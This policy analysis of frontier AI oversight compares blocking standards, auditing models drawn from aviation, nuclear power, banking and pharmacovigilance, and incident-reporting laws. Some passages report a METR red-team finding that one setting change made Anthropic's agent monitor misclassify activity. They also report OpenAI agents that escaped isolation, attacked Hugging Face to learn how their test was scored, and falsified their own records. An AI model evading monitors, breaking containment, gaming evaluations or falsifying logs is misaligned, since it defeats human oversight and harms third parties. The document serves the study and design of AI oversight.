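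The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process for developers. Under any of the three bills, a developer could normally challenge a block in federal court after the regulator had imposed it, because the Administrative Procedure Act allows challenges to final decisions by federal agencies unless another statute provides otherwise. Judges usually ask whether the agency acted reasonably on the evidence it had. In a 1983 case about the NRC's assumptions on storing nuclear waste, the Supreme Court held that judges should be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

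Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge would have to rule before the government could stop a release. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. A generalist judge would therefore have to settle scientific disputes that the Supreme Court told judges in 1983 to leave largely to specialists.

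None of the four is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

### What "imminent" would exclude

Anthropic's draft allows a release to be blocked only if the model poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

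Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help a small group make a pathogen that would kill a million people, and nobody knows whether such a group exists. If the chance of an attack were 1% a year, the model would cause 10,000 deaths a year on average, 200 times the threshold in the draft. But the chance of an attack in the next 30 days would be only about 1 in 1,200, so a judge who took "imminent" to mean "about to happen" would have to allow the release. The same judge could block a different model if a known gang was about to use it to shut down a hospital and kill 51 patients, even though that attack would kill far fewer people.

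Nobody could defend the 1% figure either. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case, so every gap in knowledge would favour release, and the gaps are widest for the worst harms. The test works best for harms that someone can already foresee.

Other laws that protect people from disasters of this size cover risks that are less than imminent. HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people is a chance of 1 in 5,000 a year, which is far from imminent. California's SB 53 uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion as Anthropic's draft, but it covers "foreseeable and material" risks. California applies that definition to what companies must assess and report, so a somewhat stricter test is reasonable when the government wants to stop a product altogether, but "imminent" is much stricter than "material".

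Judges might also read "imminent" more broadly. An American law on hazardous waste lets courts order a clean-up when waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment". In 1996 the Supreme Court explained that the threat must exist now, although people may not feel its effects until later. By that reasoning, a model on public sale that can design a pathogen might be an imminent danger even if no attack were under way. But the words "may present" lower the waste law's standard of proof, and the reported wording of Anthropic's draft has no such phrase.

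Mining law offers a better definition of imminent danger. American inspectors can order miners out of a mine if a condition could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously harm someone before the operator can fix it. Whether a danger is imminent therefore depends on how long a remedy would take. For a model that runs on a company's computers, a regulator could compare how quickly the company could cut off an attacker with how quickly the attacker could do damage. For an open-weight model there is no remedy, so any serious harm that officials could reasonably expect would count as imminent, however far off. They would still have to show that the harm could reasonably be expected, which may be impossible for a vast danger that nobody has quantified.

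The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act could run into the same difficulty, since "immediate" is close in meaning to "imminent". That would matter less because the Commerce Secretary would also have an ordinary power to block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A strict test suits an emergency order that takes effect before anyone has heard the developer's side, but it makes much less sense as the only test for blocking a model.

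### The argument over Anthropic's draft

Critics say the draft would make dangerous models harder to stop. In June the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models without going to court. Under the draft, it would first have to persuade a judge, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. Hashim reports that the draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, whereas the SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills all leave stronger state laws in place. Since the Commerce Department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model, only Congress could tighten the rules.

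Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects to the instructions for the judge. The judge must consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public (the lost benefit B in the release threshold), but the draft does not mention the harm that the public might suffer without a block (the possible loss L). A sensible judge would probably consider both anyway, but only the developer's lawyers could point to a list of harms in the statute.

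Anthropic has defended the draft in general terms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) repeats a spokesperson's statement that the draft contains proposals the company has advocated since June, which the spokesperson called "sensible policies". After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Cimino made a weaker commitment on the other complaints, suggesting that later proposals would deal with some of them. Neither statement included a promise to change the word "imminent" or the role of the court.

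Anthropic's recent experience supports the draft better than the company's own argument does. Anthropic has been fighting the Defense Department since February over an attempt to label it a supply chain risk, and then lost its newest models to export controls under unpublished rules. It has good reason to want a judge to review the government's actions against it. The Center for American Progress, which wants Congress to regulate frontier AI, also asks for mandatory disclosure and court review whenever a president restricts a model. Hashim thinks that this experience explains the draft, and that Anthropic put its own protection ahead of the public's.

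A law could protect developers from a vindictive official without making the government go to court first. For example, the regulator could stop a release for 30 days on its written finding of a serious risk, and would then need a judge's approval to extend the stop. In the earlier example, a release was worth $10 billion if the system was safe. If that benefit builds up evenly over a year, a 30-day stop loses about $0.8 billion. If the stop gave officials time to prevent a loss of $1,000 billion, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of that loss was above about 1 in 1,200. An official acting out of spite could do only limited damage in 30 days, though the law would need to prevent repeated stops on the same evidence.

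### The European Commission's powers

The European Union already has a law of roughly this kind. It lets developers release a general-purpose model without prior approval, but the European Commission's enforcement powers, in force since 2 August 2026, allow its AI Office to act in three main steps.

The Commission can demand documents and information from the provider. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider is following the rules, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators can get access through the provider's interface or to the source code. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can require the provider to comply with the rules, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market.

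The Commission can order measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern". This test is much easier to apply than "imminent" when nobody can quantify the harm. Officials must have evidence, but they do not have to show that a disaster is close or calculate its probability. A model that reliably guided testers through the hardest steps of making a pathogen could meet the test, even if nobody knew how many people wanted to make one.

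A provider that disobeys can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A developer that expected to earn several billion from a model might consider paying the fine, though it would risk its relationship with a regulator that also oversees all its later models.

The greater weakness is timing, because the Commission usually has to gather documents and evaluate a model before it can order anything, and it might not start until after the release. It gets some warning, since a provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the training-compute threshold for systemic risk. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

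Providers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, but a decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. A provider told to withdraw a model would therefore normally have to do so while the case went on. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could presumably keep the model on sale until the government won.

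## Who does the checking

Before a regulator can order a model off the market, someone has to find out whether the model is dangerous. The regulator can send its own inspectors, authorise some of the company's employees to check on its behalf, or rely on private auditors. The company's engineers know the product best, but the company sets their pay and decides their promotions. Government inspectors don't depend on the company for either, though they see less of the work and often understand less of it. A private auditor's independence depends mostly on who hires it.

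Suppose a company's engineers find 90% of serious faults but report only 60% of those they find, because each report delays the launch. They report 54% of all serious faults. Government inspectors who find half of the faults and report 95% of those do slightly worse, at about 48%. If the two groups work independently, at least one of them reports about 76% of serious faults. The second check adds much less if inspectors see only the documents the engineers give them.

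### How aviation delegates its checks

In the United States, the FAA leaves most of the checking of a new airliner to the manufacturer's employees, who legally act on the FAA's behalf. The main reason is cost. In 2019 the agency's acting head told Congress that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees belonged to the unit authorised to act for the FAA, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 staff.

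| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Choose the safety rules that apply, and any exemptions | FAA |
| Plan how to show that the design meets each rule | Manufacturer, with the FAA's agreement |
| Choose which findings to delegate | FAA |
| Review the tests and analysis, and find that the design meets each rule | Authorised employees for delegated findings, FAA engineers for the rest |
| Set the minimum training for pilots | FAA |
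| Issue the type certificate, which approves the design | FAA |

The FAA normally makes findings about new or unusual features itself and delegates those about familiar ones, but it can change what it delegates during a project. For the 737 MAX, it began by delegating 28 of 87 certification plans, each of which covers one part of the design. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

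### How a dangerous function got through

MCAS was the control program behind the two 737 MAX crashes. Boeing added it because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some steep, fast turns. In the original design, MCAS switched on only when both the wing's angle to the oncoming air and the g-force were high. It could then push the nose down by tilting the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees.

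Boeing's engineers rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, because they assumed pilots would start to correct it within about three seconds. FAA rules forbid any design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

Boeing already had evidence against that assumption. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the outcome catastrophic. Investigators for the House of Representatives later found that four of Boeing's authorised employees knew about this test and none told the FAA.

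In early 2016, flight tests showed that the aircraft also handled poorly at low speed. Boeing removed the g-force condition and raised the limit on how far MCAS could tilt the tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Its engineers decided the old hazard rating still applied. They didn't properly examine what would happen if MCAS switched on again each time a pilot corrected it, as happened more than 20 times in the first crash. According to a 2019 *Seattle Times* investigation, the safety assessment Boeing gave the FAA still listed the 0.6-degree limit.

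Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. The training officials agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA made the training decision itself, as it was supposed to, but got it wrong because it relied on an out-of-date description from Boeing.

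Pressure inside Boeing made such gaps more likely. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported undue pressure. House investigators also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour. Economists call this regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. George Stigler, who set out the theory in 1971, thought industries seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture can happen without bribery, because an office of fewer than 50 people needs the manufacturer to explain its aircraft and may gradually adopt the manufacturer's view of what is safe.

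### What Congress changed, and what delegation achieved

In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened it. The FAA must now approve each engineer who joins a manufacturer's unit. It cannot delegate findings about certain critical features until it reviews the assumptions behind them, including those about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Managers who interfere with authorised employees face fines.

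An expert panel created under the same law reported in 2024 that Boeing had made interference harder by reorganising its unit, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. The FAA can also take delegated work back. In 2019 its own inspectors took over the final sign-off of each new 737 MAX, and in September 2025 the agency let Boeing resume that job in alternate weeks.

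Flying became much safer while the FAA relied on delegation. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell from about 1 in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk was about 39 times lower in the later period, even though it includes both 737 MAX crashes. Other factors contributed to the improvement, but delegation clearly didn't prevent it.

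Delegation probably worked because crashes are hard to hide. Investigators publish the causes, and a manufacturer with a bad record loses sales. An AI company's employees have less reason to be careful about a harm that may never happen, or that nobody could trace back to their model.

### Inspectors who work at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does much more of the checking itself. In the decades after the Three Mile Island accident, it usually stationed two resident inspectors at each plant. Resident inspectors have offices on the site and can go almost anywhere an employee can. The plant's staff are not allowed to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. To stop inspectors from growing too close to the people they watch, the NRC moves them to another site after at most seven years.

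The plants pay for most of the inspections through fees, but they don't choose the inspectors and can't end the arrangement if they dislike the findings. So who controls an inspector's job seems to matter more than who pays for it.

Two resident inspectors cannot check everything at a plant with hundreds of workers, and they can miss a serious problem even when they are stationed there permanently. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure cooling water. The plant had resident inspectors throughout. NRC staff had wanted it to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced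 that decision.

### Examiners inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to let outsiders work in their offices too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes assessments in which independent evaluators get roughly the same access as employees to a developer's systems, staff and documents. In the first, in March 2026, METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. By changing a single setting, the evaluator could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that a monitor was much less likely to see it. A separate bug kept the system from monitoring subagents, the helpers that an agent starts. METR called the first flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure, so testing from outside would probably have missed it.

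The second assessment had more trouble with access. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, planned two days at OpenAI and stayed for six. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse, and gave much of this work to AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000 and were often unreliable.

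Two visits are too few to show how good such audits usually are. Both required the company's consent, and each covered only a small part of its work. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay permanently, because a company's monitoring changes all the time and findings soon go out of date, as the safety assessment for MCAS did. They also recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. The evaluators would control the text, and the company could remove only sensitive information.

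It would be a mistake for contracts to let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish, though this has been mentioned as a way to reassure nervous developers. If companies withdrew from the audits that went badly, the public would read only about the ones that went well.

Voluntary access also penalises companies that cooperate. Charnock and colleagues point out that a court may order an evaluator to hand over its findings, which exposes a participating developer to lawsuits and bad publicity that rivals who refuse access avoid. Legally requiring every frontier developer to grant access would remove that disadvantage.

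The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators, a plan that Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared to banking supervision. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC story, includes a reply from Julie Andersen Hill, a banking regulation specialist at the University of Wyoming. Bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or replace its managers, and in extreme cases the government can close it. Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. Hill thinks they are much like an internal compliance department if the company picks them, limits what they see and can ignore their conclusions.

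Her criticism applies less to the government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act, who would work for an agency that could block a release. Hill also concedes that bank examiners have failed to prevent major collapses and that critics often accuse them of being too close to the banks. The NRC's seven-year limit is an obvious rule to copy, though a shorter limit would suit AI developers, which change quickly.

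### Auditors that developers choose and pay

The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations, which are government-recognised private bodies that check whether developers meet safety requirements. In the usual design, several organisations compete, and each developer chooses and pays one. Competition could attract specialists whom a government would struggle to hire, but it also lets a developer look for the most lenient checker.

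An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that how auditors are hired can affect what they report. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to assign auditors at random to some factories, pay them a fixed fee from a central fund, and send other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely than those chosen by factories to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

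Measuring smoke is easier than judging a frontier model, so repeat checks might catch fewer bad AI audits. But a regulator could, without any new science, assign verification organisations to developers at random and pay them from a central fund, financed by a levy on every developer.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also recommends that an auditor's pay should not depend on the audit's results, but adds that this is not enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work depends on pleasing the client. This problem is worse in AI because there are so few clients. International ethics rules for accountants treat a firm's independence as at risk when one listed client supplies more than 15% of its fees for two years running. A firm that earned all its fees equally from five frontier developers would get 20% from each. It could get below 15% by also auditing other kinds of companies.

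Auditors also need a standard to check against. In October Senator Maria Cantwell proposed that developers should not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets federal standards, which the standards agency NIST would write, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*. The Illinois bill SB 315 instead provides for yearly independent audits of whether large developers comply with the bill's requirements, which include publishing a safety framework. Those audits can start sooner because they don't depend on NIST's standards, but a company with a weak framework could pass.

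### A regulator that its members fund

American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by fees from more than 3,000 member firms. It can fine or expel those firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules. In July the Trump administration was considering a similar body to vet AI models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

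Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one a few days earlier. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first but would later be required for releasing a model in the United States.

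The best argument for such a body is that it could pay enough to hire people the companies would otherwise employ. But a Council on Foreign Relations piece compares its company funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by giving public representatives a majority on its board, but critics worry that those representatives may develop conflicts of interest over time.

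Losing one member would also do little harm to FINRA's budget. If five AI developers funded a body equally, one departure would cost it a fifth of its budget, so a developer could threaten to leave as long as membership was voluntary. The writers would pay for the safety standards entirely with money from outside the industry and use the companies' money for shared testing equipment. This split is sensible because it keeps developers from influencing the definition of "safe". The writers also warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would become a prime target for spies. Charnock and colleagues' approach has an advantage here, because evaluators who work on a company's own machines don't have to take its secrets elsewhere.

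### The 31 December deadline

The accord that six companies signed in September includes an outside auditor but set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have since agreed with the administration. By 31 December, each company should hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

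Each company will write its own standards, and the auditors will start up to a month before they have those standards to check against. They have no deadline for finishing. Under the accord, they report to the board committee, according to Mascellino, so the public may never learn what they find. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu.

The internal teams resemble Boeing's authorised employees, except that they don't act for a regulator and no agency approves their members. An internal team can find a danger and still be unable to make anyone act on it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in.

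| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the checker | What access the checker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluators inside companies | Taxpayers, or companies through a levy | The government | What the law requires |
| Independent verification organisations | Usually the developer | Usually the developer, from an approved list | What the law or the regulator requires |
| Self-regulatory body | Its members | The body itself | What members allow, until membership is compulsory |
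| Auditors under the accord | The developer | The developer | What the contract allows |

Government evaluators are in the strongest position on who chooses the evaluator and how much access the evaluator gets. The other arrangements would be much better if the regulator assigned the auditors and the law guaranteed them the same access that employees have.

### Too few people to do it

All of these plans need people who understand frontier models and don't work for the companies that build them. The Council on Foreign Relations' writers expect this talent to be the scarcest resource. Charnock and colleagues recommend covering at least three areas in each company: the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on them, and whether models behave as intended. With a team of four for each area, covering five developers would take 60 full-time evaluators. METR's visit to Anthropic took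 one person three weeks and covered only part of one area.

The same few experts also move between roles. *Trust but Verify*, the November study of California's AI law, names 18 writers and advisers and discloses that one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California Office of Emergency Services, to which developers must send summaries of their risk assessments. None of this is improper, and regulators benefit from hiring people who know the subject. But an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be lenient with it now. *Frontier AI Auditing* also notes that many experts already own shares in AI companies.

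For a year after they leave government, senior American bank examiners may not take a job with a bank they supervised. A similar rule for AI evaluators would protect their independence but put off some applicants, so a government would have to pay more. Congress already lets financial regulators pay more than the normal civil service scale.

Examiners would also need training, and the NRC takes up to two years to qualify a new inspector. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in July 2027 and the government began hiring at once, examiners who trained for two years would be ready in July 2029, six months after the act's routine testing was due to begin.

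## Watching for harm after release

Even a fully staffed team of examiners would miss some harms, because they appear only after a developer releases a model. Some are too rare to show up in testing, like the side effects that drug trials miss. A harm that follows one conversation in 10 million will probably not appear in a test of 100,000 conversations, but a service with 100 million conversations a day will produce about ten cases in that time. Other harms develop too slowly for a four-week trial to detect, such as those that might affect someone who confides in a chatbot for three years.

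Other effects depend on how people adapt to one another. Suppose a trial lets 100 job applicants write their cover letters with AI, and more of them get interviews. Once every applicant does this, employers learn that a good letter means little and stop reading letters. The benefit measured with 100 users disappears with 100 million, and running the trial for longer would not have revealed this.

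### What medicine learns after approval

In the United States, doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect to the FDA, and drug companies must pass on serious, unexpected ones within 15 days. Statisticians then compare the reports across drugs. If heart attacks make up 4% of the reports about one drug and 1% of those about all other drugs, the ratio is 4 and the drug deserves a closer look. The ratio does not measure the risk, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of underreporting and found that typically about 94% of side effects were never reported.

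Reports of harm are most useful for unusual injuries. Doctors connected thalidomide with shortened limbs partly because so few babies are born with them. It is much harder to notice when a drug makes a common problem more common, as the painkiller Vioxx did with heart attacks.

The FDA approved Vioxx in 1999, when only about 800 trial patients had taken it for a year or more. A later trial found 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events a year for every 100 patients on Vioxx, and 0.78 for every 100 on a placebo. At those rates, 800 patients on Vioxx would have about 12 events in a year, compared with about six among 800 patients on a placebo. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about a quarter of the time. A doctor with 30 patients on the drug would have seen one extra case every four or five years.

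The results of a trial of about 8,000 people in 2000 were a warning that the painkiller Vioxx might cause heart attacks. The manufacturer, Merck, had run the trial to show that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. Patients on Vioxx had at least four times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen. Nobody in the trial took a placebo, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favoured the second explanation, and the FDA did not add the finding to the drug's label until 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a placebo trial settled the question. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

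In 2007 Congress gave the FDA more power to require studies and label changes after approval. It also told the agency to build a system for searching the insurance and medical records of at least 100 million patients. The system can compare people who took a drug with similar people who did not, so it does not depend on a doctor suspecting that the drug caused harm.

Nobody can yet do the same for AI. A company that hosts a model has its users' conversations but does not know what happened to those users afterwards. Hospitals, schools and employers know what happened to people but not how they used AI. A regulator could start by linking the two kinds of record for a large sample of volunteers.

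### How aviation learns from near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake on the same approach and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The FAA set up a national scheme for reporting near misses the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took it over in 1976. NASA removes names before it shares a report. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. The scheme now gets roughly 100,000 reports a year.

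After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. It can subpoena records and witnesses, but it cannot write rules or fine anyone, and nobody can use its conclusions about the cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The manufacturer's engineers may help with the investigation, but its lawyers and insurers may not take part. The board is independent of the FAA because the FAA's decisions may have contributed to an accident, as they did with the 737 MAX.

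### What makes people report

Denmark changed its law in 2001 to protect air traffic controllers and pilots who reported their own mistakes. Reports in Danish air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Denmark also made it an offence not to report, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the protection and how much from the duty. Other schemes suggest that people also report more when the form is short and they can see that somebody acted on earlier reports.

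Companies have different incentives from pilots, who may die if a known danger goes unfixed. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost an AI company $20 million in lost contracts and legal fees, and that a concealed incident has a 10% chance of coming out. If it does, the company bears the same $20 million plus a penalty. The penalty would have to exceed $180 million for reporting to be cheaper on average than concealment. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. At that maximum, reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 95%. This calculation leaves out the damage a cover-up can do to a company's reputation, but it shows why it matters to protect whistleblowers, who raise the chance of discovery.

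AI oversight would probably work best if it copied both halves of aviation's reporting system. Developers would have to report serious incidents and would face penalties if they didn't. They could also report near misses confidentially to a body that does not punish them. Anonymity would be harder to keep than in aviation because there are only about five frontier developers, and readers could often guess which one had the near miss.

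### The incident-reporting laws

California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define in much the same way. *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury. The second is loss of control over a model, resulting in death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

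New York copied these definitions in *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the same four kinds for Illinois. The state's governor signed the law on 6 July, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026).

| Law | Duties start | Usual deadline | Who receives the report |
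|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | January 2027 | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | January 2028 | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office |

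The starting dates for New York and Illinois come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then tell the police or another suitable authority. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the 72-hour period in Illinois begins when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. New York has a similar rule, so a developer in either state cannot delay its report by investigating slowly.

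The European definition of a serious incident is broader. It covers a malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The code of practice gives developers two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. High-risk systems, such as hiring software, will have their own deadlines once the rules for them apply.

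In all three states, members of the public can also report incidents. California and New York keep the reports out of public records and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 and 2028. This protects trade secrets, but other developers may learn too little from a summary to fix the same fault in their own systems. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and think California still has to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

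The state laws leave out most second-order harms because they cover specific incidents. California's reporting form requires the date of the incident, as does the one that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes. A gradual fall in hiring, a decline in students' writing, or a shift in what millions of people believe has no such date. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in a year, in 60 separate conversations, California's frontier law would probably not count any of them, because no single incident would reach 50 deaths and the developer would not have lost control of the model. The European definition could cover each death, but only if somebody could connect it to the chatbot.

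### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident of July 2026 is a good test of these laws. During an OpenAI security test, about 1,200 AI agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and that the agents accessed five customer datasets.

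It isn't clear that any of the four laws required a report. Nobody died, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so in California only the category for deception might apply. The agents did falsify parts of their own records on a small scale, in at least 7% of the transcripts investigators examined. Lawyers could argue about whether a security test counts as a test "designed to elicit" deception, and whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The reporting duties in New York and Illinois had not begun. The EU's AI Act generally does not cover testing before release, and about 95% of the agents ran on a research model OpenAI did not intend to release.

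OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway and invited outsiders in. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent the six days at its offices described earlier, and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An investigator with the NTSB's powers would have worked on very different terms:

| | The July investigation | With the NTSB's powers |
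|---|---|---|
| Questions | Seven, agreed with OpenAI, on events from 26 June to 13 July | Whatever the investigator considers relevant |
| Records | About 285 transcripts that OpenAI selected, then a much fuller set after METR noted gaps | A legal duty to preserve records, and subpoenas for them |
| Staff | Nine researchers who agreed to talk | Testimony under subpoena |
| The main model | No access, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it | A demand for access, enforceable in court |
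| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | The investigator decides, with legal protection for trade secrets |

METR received free use of OpenAI's models but no other payment, and described the company as very forthcoming. It also said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted it. The investigators could therefore explain much of what the agents did and why. But they admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators, and said this had affected their judgement during editing. An investigator that companies could not refuse would have less reason to worry about this.

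The agreed questions also left out what an accident investigator would probably most want to know. METR could not examine the unauthorised message boards that OpenAI's agents had used since May, the agents' further compromise of the company's own systems after 13 July, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. The message boards resemble United's near miss in 1974, because they were a warning weeks before the serious event. METR's questions did not cover why that warning failed, though nobody can say whether earlier reports would have prevented the attack.

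Some difficulties would have remained even with a subpoena. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, and most were missing some of the agent's activity. METR read them with the help of AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that these agents had misled it. Aviation regulators dealt with a similar problem by requiring aircraft to carry recorders that survive a crash. An AI regulator could require time-stamped logs on a system that the agents cannot access, and give investigators a separately developed model to help read them.

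California's attorney general has since tried to compel more disclosure, serving OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and suing it on 16 November. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, which it said every major AI laboratory had found.

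In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations complained to the Senate that AI companies were not fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. Stanciuc reported that OpenAI itself asked Congress that month to make incident reporting mandatory.

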